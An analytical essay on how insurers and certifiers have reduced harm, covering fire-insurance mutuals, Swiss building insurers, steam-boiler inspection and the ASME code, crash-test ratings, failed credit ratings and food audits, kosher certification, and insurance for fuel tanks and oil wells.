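The mutuals' methods were fairly casual until the late 1870s. The president or secretary of each company visited a mill about once a year, usually just before its policy expired, and the mutuals relied heavily on the memories of two long-serving officers. When Atkinson took over in Boston, he cancelled policies on mills that could not meet a proper standard, introduced quarterly inspections and had the company's past losses sorted into ten classes. Losses had consumed more than 60 percent of the premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. He raised rates and demanded better protection where losses had been heavy.

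In 1880 Atkinson told his associates that automatic sprinklers must become a condition of cover, whatever they cost. Some were sceptical and two were firmly opposed. The work took twenty years, with more than half of it done in the first ten. Atkinson's figures for the Boston company give the following rates.

| Boston Manufacturers Mutual | Cents per $100 insured |
|---|---|
| Premium deposit, 1850–51 | 100 |
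| Premium deposit, 1878 | 85 |
| Average fire losses, 1850–1900 | 16.5 |
| Losses Atkinson expected with full protection | 10 or less |

Atkinson understood that the early mutuals had charged three-quarters of what shareholder-owned companies charged to insure the same property, so the shareholder-owned companies' price in 1850 would have been about 133 cents. Members of the mutuals ultimately paid less than their deposits, because the mutuals returned much of the money as dividends.

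These figures come from the company's president. They do not show how far losses fell after 1880, because the 16.5 cents is an average over fifty years and the 10 cents is a forecast. About 130 of the company's 1,927 fires caused roughly four-fifths of its losses, so a few years that happened to have fewer large fires could easily look like progress.

Atkinson put the cost of sprinklers at about 1 percent of a mill's value. If they reduced annual losses from 16.5 cents to 10 cents per $100 of value, they would pay for themselves in about fifteen years. This probably understates the saving, because many mills already had sprinklers during part of the fifty years. He thought avoiding interruptions to a profitable business was perhaps the greater benefit. Mill owners who ran their own insurer had a financial reason to count lost production, unlike an insurer that paid only for burnt property.

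### The laboratory and the FM mark

Atkinson studied old fires and found causes that nobody had thought worth investigating. Broken lanterns were prominent among them, and he could not find a safe lantern in the mills. He and a manufacturer took five years to develop a better one. He also found that most mineral lubricating oils evaporated rapidly at the temperature of a hot bearing, which helped fires spread. When he warned the oil makers that he would tell members not to buy their products, they threatened to sue him, then changed their methods. A year later he could find none of the bad oil on the market when he wanted some for an experiment.

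Any mill could buy the safer oil, including mills that had never paid the mutuals anything. The mutuals even encouraged this free riding by giving plans and test reports to architects, engineers and prospective members without charge. Their own members gained enough to make the research worthwhile. Several members told Atkinson that in two years they had saved more on lubricants than they had spent on insurance.

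*Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a biographical article, dates the mutuals' testing laboratories to 1886. By 1900 the associated companies together ran a laboratory in the basement of a Boston office building, where experts tested equipment in which they had no financial interest. One experiment with captive rats showed that they could light matches by gnawing them. The mutuals published lists of acceptable sprinklers, pumps, hose and electrical fittings, and named reliable makers. They listed enough hose makers to maintain competition, since a monopoly would have raised the price of protection for their members.

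Three surviving factory mutuals merged in 1999 to form FM Global, an international commercial property insurer now called FM and still owned by its policyholders. FM traces its origins to an insurer's refusal to give Allen a discount. Its certification arm, FM Approvals, tests fire-protection equipment and other products, and lets makers whose products pass use the FM Approved mark. The makers pay for the tests, as they do at Underwriters Laboratories. But FM also insures many of the buildings that use the equipment, so it can lose far more than a testing fee if it approves a bad sprinkler.

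### Choosing safe mills or making mills safer

The mutuals' losses were low partly because they selected safer mills. Suppose that, of ten mills of equal value, five lose 10 cents per $100 each year and five lose 30 cents. A mutual that admits only the safer five can report losses at half the industry average without preventing any fires. The average for the insurers left with the other five rises from 20 cents to 30, and the total damage stays the same.

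Atkinson's best evidence of improvement concerns paper mills, which had far larger fire losses than other mills, partly because of the long, hollow roofs above their machines. The mutuals kept many of these mills as customers but charged them higher rates until the owners corrected the faults. In 1887 they organised a separate Paper Mill Mutual so that owners serving as directors could learn about safe construction. In the next decade or so, the Boston company had no loss above $5,000 on any paper mill. It may have refused some of the worst mills, but the rebuilding probably accounts for much of the change.

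Strict admission rules can also make mills safer. An owner who replaces a dangerous roof to join a mutual has reduced the risk of fire, but the mutual's records will show his mill as a good risk from the day he joined. Anyone who looked only at members' losses would mistake this improvement for the selection of mills that were already safe.

A better test would follow mills before and after they joined the mutual and compare them with similar mills that did not join. If future members already had fewer fires, the mutual was selecting safer mills. If their losses then fell further than those of the other mills, membership was probably making them safer. Total losses across all mills would provide another check, because they do not change when a safe mill moves from one insurer to another.

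Trout describes a recent American study of car insurance that separated the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to choose it. Drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer while monitored.

### Swiss monopolies that insure every building

The factory mutuals covered only about 4 percent of American fire risks in 1900. Atkinson considered mutual insurance unsafe in crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour whom the mutual could not control. A public monopoly differs from a mutual in that it insures the neighbour as well as the careful owner.

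In nineteen of Switzerland's 26 cantons, owners must insure their buildings with their canton's monopoly insurer. The insurer cannot improve its results by leaving the riskiest buildings to a competitor, and it keeps the savings from any fire it prevents because owners cannot move to another company. Cantonal insurers also help run the fire services. Because they cover every house in a district, they keep nearly all the savings from a better fire brigade.

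In *The Limits of Competition* (1996), von Ungern-Sternberg compared these cantons with the seven where private insurers compete. He found that the monopolies charged 70 percent less for a very similar product, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates. One of the main reasons the private companies charged more was that they spent more on sales and administration. Trout's evidence on monopoly insurers comes mainly from Gebhard Kirchgässner's later study of the same market.

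A monopoly may charge lower premiums because it has fewer fires, lower overheads, or both. The Swiss price supervisor, the Preisüberwacher, separated these effects by dividing the premium rate by the damage rate, which gives the premium collected for each franc of damage. Felder and Brinkmann (1996) made a similar comparison for 1984 to 1994 in *Deregulierung der Gebäudeversicherung im Europäischen Binnenmarkt* and found that the monopolies collected 47 francs less in premiums than the private insurers for every 100 francs of damage.

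This difference is too small to explain a 70 percent gap in prices. If private insurers had collected just 100 francs for every 100 francs of damage, leaving nothing for expenses, the monopolies would have collected 53, or 47 percent less. If private insurers had collected 200, the monopolies would have collected 153, or about 24 percent less. If both studies are right and measured premiums in the same way, damage rates in the monopoly cantons must have been more than 40 percent lower.

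The price gap now seems to be narrower. Comparis, a Swiss price-comparison site, gives typical annual premiums for a house worth 800,000 francs as 260 to 570 francs from a cantonal insurer and 340 to 800 from a private one, which makes the cantonal premiums roughly a quarter lower. According to Comparis, 30 percent of cantonal premiums pay for prevention. The share is similar in Lucerne, where moneyland.ch's *Cost of Mandatory House Insurance in Switzerland* lists 40 centimes of premium and 15 of prevention contribution per 1,000 francs for a brick or concrete building.

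The main objection to the comparison is that the cantons differ in other ways. The seven with private insurers include mountainous Uri and Valais, where floods and avalanches threaten buildings regardless of who insures them. Differences in building materials and distance to a fire station could also affect losses. Some of the monopolies' higher prevention spending may go to fire brigades, which cantons without a public insurer can fund from taxes. That would make the monopolies' low premiums more impressive, since they would also cover firefighting, but it would weaken the claim that their cantons do more to prevent fires.

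Germany allows a comparison over time because several of its regions had similar monopolies until the mid-1990s. Felder and Brinkmann found that between 1980 and 1994 these too charged less per unit of damage, by 21 percentage points. Within five years of the monopolies ending, small customers' premium rates had risen by about half and insurers' contributions to fire prevention had fallen steeply. Differences between regions cannot easily explain changes within the same region, so this is stronger evidence that competition reduced spending on prevention, though it does not show how many additional fires resulted.

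The economist Emons proposes that competition can raise prices and damage rates through the way insurers sort houses. Suppose an insurer's inspection mistakes 20 percent of dangerous houses for safe ones. A monopoly will then charge those houses the low rate. With three insurers inspecting independently, owners can apply to each in turn, and about 49 percent of those with dangerous houses will get the low rate from at least one. Losses among supposedly safe houses rise, so their premiums must rise too, although no house has become more likely to burn. But sorting cannot raise total damage across a region where every house remains insured, so regional totals show the effect of prevention better than one company's losses do.

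In the Swiss monopoly cantons, increases in damage have led to more spending on prevention, probably because natural disasters put political pressure on public insurers. A canton that spends heavily may therefore be one that has recently suffered severe floods, so comparing regional totals could make useful prevention appear ineffective. Comparing neighbouring villages on either side of a cantonal border, with similar buildings and weather, would show more clearly what the spending achieves.

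## Insurers of steam boilers and cars

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) built a business on prevention by selling inspection and insurance together, though it had no monopoly and its customers did not own it. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* traces the company to a club of young Connecticut businessmen who began meeting in 1857 to discuss practical science. American boilers were then exploding almost once every four days, and most people considered the explosions acts of God. The club's members thought boilers burst when the pressure inside exceeded what the metal could bear, and that better construction and regular inspection would prevent this. They started the company in 1866, a year after an explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people.

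A factory owner could not easily tell a thorough inspection from a careless one. If the inspector's employer also insured the boiler, it could lose money if he missed a crack, so the insurance served as a guarantee of the inspection. It also gave the owner a reason to let the inspector in. In January 1871, HSB's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 163 dangerous defects, about one for every six boilers, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint from Scientific American.

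### Recovering the cost of inspection

HSB charged for inspections through its premiums. A rival could still poach a customer whose boiler HSB had made safer, but plates corrode and joints crack, so the rival would soon have to send its own inspector or accept a growing risk. Most of what HSB spent on inspecting a boiler kept it safe for about a year, and HSB collected a premium for that year.

A large market share helped an insurer cover costs that do not depend on the number of boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that HSB had 2,500 boilers in its care in 1869. If research into cracked joints cost 5,000 a year and reduced expected losses by 1 per boiler, an insurer with 2,500 boilers would recover only half its spending, while one with 10,000 would save twice what it spent. An insurer with many customers in each town also spends less on travel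 per inspection. A specialist can keep engineers busy with boilers all year, which a general insurer with only a few boilers cannot do.

HSB's market share in those years is hard to establish. Its direct share of Missouri's boiler and machinery premiums was only 1.47 percent in 2023, according to the Missouri Department of Insurance's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. That figure understates its role, because HSB also reinsures and services equipment cover that other insurers sell.

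Others also benefited from HSB's knowledge. According to HSB, its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers. A maker could follow them for boilers that HSB never insured.

### The Brockton explosion and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down much of the building on the people inside. Fifty-eight died, many of them in the fire that followed. Fire insurers charged the factory a rather low rate, and it had automatic sprinklers, but the collapse broke the sprinkler pipes.

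HSB had insured the boiler. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in HSB's own magazine, *The Locomotive*, states that the boiler had been under inspection since it was built in 1891, and that an inspector had examined the inside less than three months before the explosion and found no defects. The New England Historical Society puts the last internal inspection about a year before the explosion. Either way, the inspector probably could not have seen the fault, because the boiler's makers had overlapped the edges of its steel plates and riveted them together, and a crack between two plates could run deep along the joint before anything leaked.

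Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test would find such a crack. Three of them worked for boiler insurers, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the other two were state inspectors. The danger had been known since at least 1897, when American Machinist reported the death of an HSB inspector named Shields in an accident in which a boiler ruptured at a joint hidden by brickwork. The man who examined the fragments thought that only cutting the boiler to pieces would have revealed the crack.

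Inspection could not solve this problem because the design hid the damage. An insurer could have refused to cover boilers with lap joints, but it would probably have lost their owners to a less demanding competitor. A law that applied to every new boiler would not have this weakness.

The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, a different body from the fire insurers' National Board, says that Massachusetts spent two years on legislation after the Grover disaster and created a Board of Boiler Rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then developed a national code over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers, and the first nationwide rules for building stationary boilers followed in 1915. Boilers still exploded in Massachusetts under the state rules. US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*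 records 17 deaths from an explosion in December 1910. The engineer, who was among the dead, had reportedly told his son that the boiler was not fit to run. Grover's chief engineer, who also died, had distrusted his boiler too.

ASME writes the code but leaves most of the inspecting to others. An authorised inspector, often an insurance company's employee, checks the manufacturer's work while a boiler is being built and signs the report on it. The manufacturer pays for the inspection, so some of the issuer-pays problem remains. Once the boiler is in use, state law usually requires periodic inspections, and insurers' engineers carry out many of these.

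South Carolina, for example, requires an annual inspection of high-pressure boilers and accepts an insurance certificate as proof if it shows that the boiler passed. Inspectors employed by companies must pass an examination or hold an equivalent licence, and the state may not pay them. They may inspect boilers that their employer insures or operates, and an employer that operates the boiler is judging itself. An owner who drops his insurance saves less because he must still obtain an inspection.

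In 2005, South Carolina became the last state to regulate boilers. Over thirty years, 27 legislators had sponsored 20 bills, and businesses that used pressure equipment had opposed them. The successful bill left out pressure vessels, such as tanks of compressed gas, whose inclusion had caused most of the opposition. After the bill passed the state Senate, a boiler explosion killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill.

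### Fewer deaths, more boilers

HSB counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, including 47 in sawmills and other woodworking mills (Scientific American, *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, March 1881). *Steam*, an early handbook on boilers, lists 198 explosions for 1887 but says that many went unrecorded. The recent figures below come from the boiler inspectors' National Board, as reported in ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents* (2000) and Engineered Systems' *Boiler injuries increase in 2001*.

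| Year | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 259 | 555 |
| 1998 | 9 | 31 |
| 1999 | 21 | 136 |
| 2000 | 14 | 27 |
| 2001 | 12 | 84 |

The recent figures include accidents with other pressure vessels, so they overstate deaths from boilers. The country also has far more boilers than it did. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* estimates that about 100,000 were in service in 1890, but makers registered more than 150,000 new ones with the National Board in the year to June 2005 alone. Nearly three-quarters of the new boilers were small, however, and would do less damage if they burst.

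The number of explosions did not fall during HSB's first two decades, but boilers multiplied and their typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. HSB's inspectors may therefore have prevented many explosions without reducing the national total.

The later fall has several possible causes besides the code. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, welded seams replaced riveted ones, and automatic controls took over from engineers, who could tire. Nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed without consistent yearly figures from before and after each state adopted the code. The improvement has also not been steady. ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports to err is human* gives 40 percent more deaths for 1997 to 2001 than for the previous five years. With totals this small, a few bad accidents can produce such a rise.

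### One letter against a competitor

Because many laws incorporate the boiler code, the power to interpret it is worth money. The code requires heating boilers to have a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that shuts off the fuel before the water gets low enough for the boiler to overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when Hydrolevel, a small competitor, introduced a cutoff with a brief delay, which prevented unnecessary shutdowns when the water surged and bubbled. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

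Justice Blackmun (1982) described what happened next in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply and avoided consulting his subcommittee by calling the reply unofficial.

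The reply went out on ASME's stationery and warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. This was misleading, because a delayed cutoff could still act in time if it was placed high enough on the boiler. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

Hardin was an executive vice-president of HSB. He had a reason to want an accurate ruling, since HSB would pay for explosions that a bad cutoff failed to prevent. But International Telephone and Telegraph, the conglomerate that held a controlling interest in HSB, bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. An insurer whose owner also sells the equipment has an interest in those sales, which may outweigh the cost of claims.

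After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the letter also confirmed "the intent" of the earlier reply and included a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

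The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law. Five of the six justices held that ASME was liable even if it had neither approved of the scheme nor gained from it, because the volunteers had acted with the authority of its name. They reasoned that excusing ASME for not knowing about such schemes would encourage it not to look for them. Justice Powell objected in dissent that McDonnell & Miller and HSB had settled for $725,000 and $75,000, while ASME, a non-profit, had faced a judgment of about $7.5 million. ASME later settled for $4.75 million.

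The steel producers in the plastic conduit dispute needed 230 recruits to win their vote, but McDonnell & Miller needed only one letter. It was among the 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries that ASME received about the boiler code each year. ASME has since published its written answers, so competitors can challenge a biased answer.

### Crash ratings that anyone can use

American car insurers compete for customers, but since 1959 they have jointly funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research body that now crash-tests new cars and publishes the results for free. It rates each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test. It buys most of its cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one.

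In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for copying car insurance in AI regulation and attributes this funding to the insurers' duty to pay claims. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers save money when cars injure fewer people.

As with fire research, though, an insurer that contributed nothing would also benefit. Insurers probably pay anyway partly because the contribution is small. If they collected $300 billion a year in premiums and the Institute cost $30 million a year, it would cost them one cent for every $100 in premiums. Large insurers also gain more because they cover more of the cars that the research makes safer.

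Insurers keep the savings only until competition lowers premiums, so they may value the Institute for other reasons too. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, pools their claims data by make and model, which helps them set premiums. Supporting crash research also gives insurers good publicity.

Ratings affect car design because manufacturers want to advertise good ones and fear losing sales over poor ones. In 2012 the Institute began crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit it. Most of the first luxury models it tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did as well on that side. Some manufacturers had evidently designed for the test. The Institute began rating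 the passenger's side the following year.

The best evidence that the ratings reflect real safety concerns the side-impact test that the Institute introduced in 2003. A 3,300-pound barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup truck, hit the driver's side at 31 miles an hour. Instruments in two dummies the size of small women measured the likely injuries, and engineers also rated how well the car's structure held up. In 2011, Institute researchers Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund reported that in real left-side crashes between 2000 and 2009, drivers of cars with a good rating were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one.

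All the cars in the study had side airbags, so the difference reflects more than having them. The researchers also allowed for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. They counted deaths per crash, so it would not distort the result much if careful drivers chose safer cars and crashed less often. The study shows that the test identifies safer cars, but not how many lives the Institute saved by publishing the results. Federal side-impact rules became stricter in the same period, and manufacturers would have improved some of these cars anyway.

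By 2021 nearly every new model earned a good rating in this test, so the ratings no longer helped buyers much in choosing between models. The Institute replaced it with a test that uses a 4,200-pound barrier travelling at 37 miles an hour, which carries about 80 percent more energy than the old one. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs received a good rating in the new test.

### Learning from explosions and crashes

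Car insurers learn from far more accidents than boiler insurers did. About 200 in 100,000 boilers exploded each year, so an insurer covering 2,500 boilers of average risk would have seen about five explosions a year, too few to compare one type of joint with another. American police record around six million car crashes a year, and an insurer can often tell within a year or two that a new model is expensive to repair.

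HSB partly made up for the shortage of data by recording explosions across the country, including those of boilers it did not insure. Its inspections also gave early warning, and it learned more from finding 163 dangerous defects in a month than it would have from waiting for five explosions. Inspection failed for lap joints because the cracks stayed hidden until the boiler burst. A crash test reveals a weak door the same day, before anyone has died because of it. Even so, eight years passed between the first side-impact ratings and the study that linked them to deaths.

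Crash ratings also have the advantage that car buyers are often protecting themselves and their families, whereas factory workers and neighbours did not choose the boiler. At Brockton, part of the boiler tore through the chief engineer's house and into the one next door. Civil courts held that Grover was not liable, so insurance covering its legal liability would have paid the families nothing. Even a careful boiler insurer therefore had little financial reason to take those deaths into account. The families' main help came from the shoe workers' union, which paid more than $100,000 in benefits.

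Pedestrians are in a similar position to Grover's workers, because they do not choose the cars that hit them. Weil notes that the Institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and attributes this to the insurers' liability for such injuries. That liability is often small, because many states require only about $25,000 of cover per injured person, and an insurer with that limit pays no more for a death than for a badly broken leg.

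## What separated certifiers that worked from those that failed

Fire, boiler and car insurers pay for at least some of the accidents that their testing fails to prevent. Many certifiers paid by the companies whose products they assess have no such stake, because somebody else bears the loss if a product they passed turns out to be dangerous or worthless.

Until about 1970, credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, sold their grades to investors. Then they began charging the firms that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a ratings manual that only one of them had bought. If so, the agencies began charging issuers to get around free riding, because they could refuse to grade a bond whose issuer did not pay, even though they could not stop investors from copying the grades.

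Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A few investment banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that withheld triple-A, the top grade, risked losing a lot of fees to a rival. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Lytton quotes the commission calling the agencies an "essential cog in the wheel of financial destruction". Fees may not explain all of the failed ratings, because the agencies' models relied on data from years of rising house prices, and an honest analyst with the same data could also have been badly wrong.

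A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Officials confirmed only about 700 cases, but Lytton says more than 22,000 people fell ill, presumably including those whose illness nobody reported. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and pools of stagnant water at two of the company's plants. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided not to buy from it, according to evidence at a congressional hearing in 2009. Inspectors working for a buyer could evidently see the problems, but other food manufacturers relied on audits that the company had paid for.

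### Kosher food and Lytton's conditions

Kosher certification is also issuer-pays, yet Lytton considers it highly reliable. It used to be less so. In 1925, New York City officials estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Genuine kosher meat needed a specially trained slaughterer and supervision until sale, so a butcher could save a lot of money by cheating, and customers could not see the difference. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

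Packaged food made honest certification much cheaper. A certifier could inspect a factory weekly, or sometimes only once a year, and spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of packages. The Orthodox Union, a non-profit and now the largest kosher certifier, persuaded manufacturers that its symbol would win them better positions on supermarket shelves. A manager at Duncan Hines said sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40 percent within two months of certification. The Union also paid its rabbis fixed salaries, whereas many of its competitors were individual rabbis who took their fees directly from the companies they were judging.

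New York State inspectors visited nearly 900 kosher food factories more than 3,700 times between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations of the kosher fraud law. By its own figures, the Union certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and acts on about 50. Neither set of figures includes mistakes that nobody noticed, and Lytton accepts that they are not conclusive. The state's figures are more persuasive because its inspectors did not work for the certifiers, but budget cuts in 2011 left the state's kosher division with a director and no staff.

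Lytton attributes the success of UL and the Orthodox Union to five features of their markets:

- Customers want certification enough for manufacturers to pay for it.
- Certifiers compete on their reputation for reliability.
- Certifiers and those who use their work depend on one another. An agency that certifies ice cream has to check whoever certified the vanilla, because one bad ingredient makes the whole product non-kosher.
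- A few large certifiers dominate the market, which helps them agree on standards and enforce them.
- Some users watch closely and report mistakes. For kosher food these are the roughly 8 percent of kosher consumers who are religious Jews, and for electrical goods they are the insurers.

He adds that the people involved knew one another and shared a sense of mission. Rabbis from competing agencies pray together at trade meetings, and many religious Jews believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a grave sin.

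Credit ratings had most of the five market features. Issuers paid well for them, three agencies dominated, and an agency's main asset was its reputation. The agencies also depended on one another to some extent, since one agency sometimes rated bundles containing securities that another had already rated. But few investors examined the loans behind a triple-A rating. Regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a bank could benefit from a high rating whether or not it was accurate. The few hedge funds that did examine the loans could make more money by betting against the securities than by complaining to the agency.

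Demand for food audits was also strong, because manufacturers asked their suppliers for them. But the people who ate the peanut butter never saw the auditor's name, so carelessness did little to hurt an auditor's reputation with them. Most of the manufacturers who saw the name had not looked inside the plants.

Strong demand and a few dominant firms therefore do not guarantee reliable certification. In both failures, too few users checked the certifier's work and could penalize it for mistakes. Without such users, certifiers that compete on reputation can easily start competing on leniency instead. Lytton drew his list from two successes, which can show what reliable certifiers have in common but not which of those features are necessary.

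### Leaking fuel tanks

Researchers can rarely see what would have happened without a certifier. They have better evidence on insurance, because changes in the law have altered who had to buy it and how insurers priced it.

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which corrode and can leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required most owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that covered owners for a flat fee. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank and got most of their money from a petrol tax. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

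Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer's base premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks with new ones would save about $3,300 in premiums in the first year, compared with nothing under a flat fee. Replacing them a year early would cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest, so risk-based premiums gave the owner a reason not to wait.

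*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leak rates before and after Michigan's switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states. The rates cover all sites with tanks since 1986, including those that later closed.

| Sites with a leak each year, per 100 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
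| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and most of the rest came from closures. The sites Michigan closed had been more likely to leak, though it did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois did.

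The estimate assumes that without the switch to private insurance, Michigan would have had the same drop in leaks per 100 sites as Illinois. But Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it probably had more to gain from the federal rules. If its leak rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to 3.50 per 100 sites, then private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect.

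Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because at one insurer a past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did so, since the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before purchase. The records lack installation dates for more than half of the tanks in Illinois, so the shares of the difference due to closures and to better care are less certain than the total difference. A bigger weakness is that only one state switched, so an unrelated change in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues call for similar studies there.

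The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it shows that risk-based prices can undo the moral hazard of a flat-fee fund, but not that insured owners took more care than uninsured ones would have. They may well have, because many stations are small businesses that a serious leak would bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work better than fines for such firms, which escape fines by declaring bankruptcy.

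### Texas oil and gas wells

A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or similar guarantee for liabilities it could otherwise escape. Under these guarantees, an insurer or bank promises to pay up to a set sum for damage the operator leaves behind. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a guarantee depended on the operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

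The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had until its next annual licence renewal to comply. The state assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them.

About 16 percent of firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, when about 10 percent would normally have left. The exit rate was 28 percent among the smallest fifth of firms and 7 percent among the largest fifth, where it was the same as the year before. Output at the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

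The number of wells that firms leaving the industry abandoned for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on output because it compares the years before and after the law passed in June 2001, rather than firms with and without bonds in the same month. Boomhower also could not reliably match blowouts to operators, so it is unclear whether the small firms caused fewer of them. In the article's *Online Appendix*, Boomhower uses neighbouring Louisiana, which did not change its rules at that time, as a comparison and estimates that blowouts fell by 51 percent. A national trend therefore cannot easily explain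 the whole improvement, though Louisiana has fewer operators and a somewhat different mix of large and small ones.

Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from the worst operators leaving. Compulsory cover usefully drives out firms that cannot pay for their own accidents. But a bond usually costs more than the expected damage because the insurer has to assess each firm, and the extra cost may also have driven out some small operators whose wells were worth running.

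Large firms can still avoid the cost of plugging old wells by selling them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman have since studied such sales in Texas and three other states. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that large companies sell low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a research digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. If the buyer's bond is much smaller than the cost of plugging its wells, the buyer may find it cheaper to forfeit the bond. Abandoned wells were still enough of a problem in 2025 that Texas legislators passed another bill about them, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to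 prevent more orphan wells* (2025).

### Do insurers regulate well?

Legal scholars disagree about how typical such successes are. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much of what a good regulator does, because they have to estimate how likely harm is and which precautions are worth the money. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz emphasised the limits of insurers as regulators in a 2022 article. Trout lists the sceptics' evidence, which includes insurers who charged too little for risk to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout adds that both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm; they disagree about how often, how much and under what conditions.

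Some of the supporters' examples prove less than they seem to, because the buyer already wanted safety. A factory owner who wants a safe boiler may buy insurance for the inspections that come with it, since the insurer's engineers do them better than his own staff would.

The sceptics' position is strongest where an insurer must spend its own money to make a client safer. Suppose it spends 500 teaching a factory to store solvents properly, which cuts the factory's expected losses by 300 a year. The insurer more than recovers the 500 if it keeps the client for two years at the same premium. But a rival that spent nothing on the training can offer the factory 200 off in the second year and still make 100 more than it would have without the training. The first insurer then either loses the client or matches the discount, and either way it does not recover its 500. If it expects this, it will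 not offer the training.

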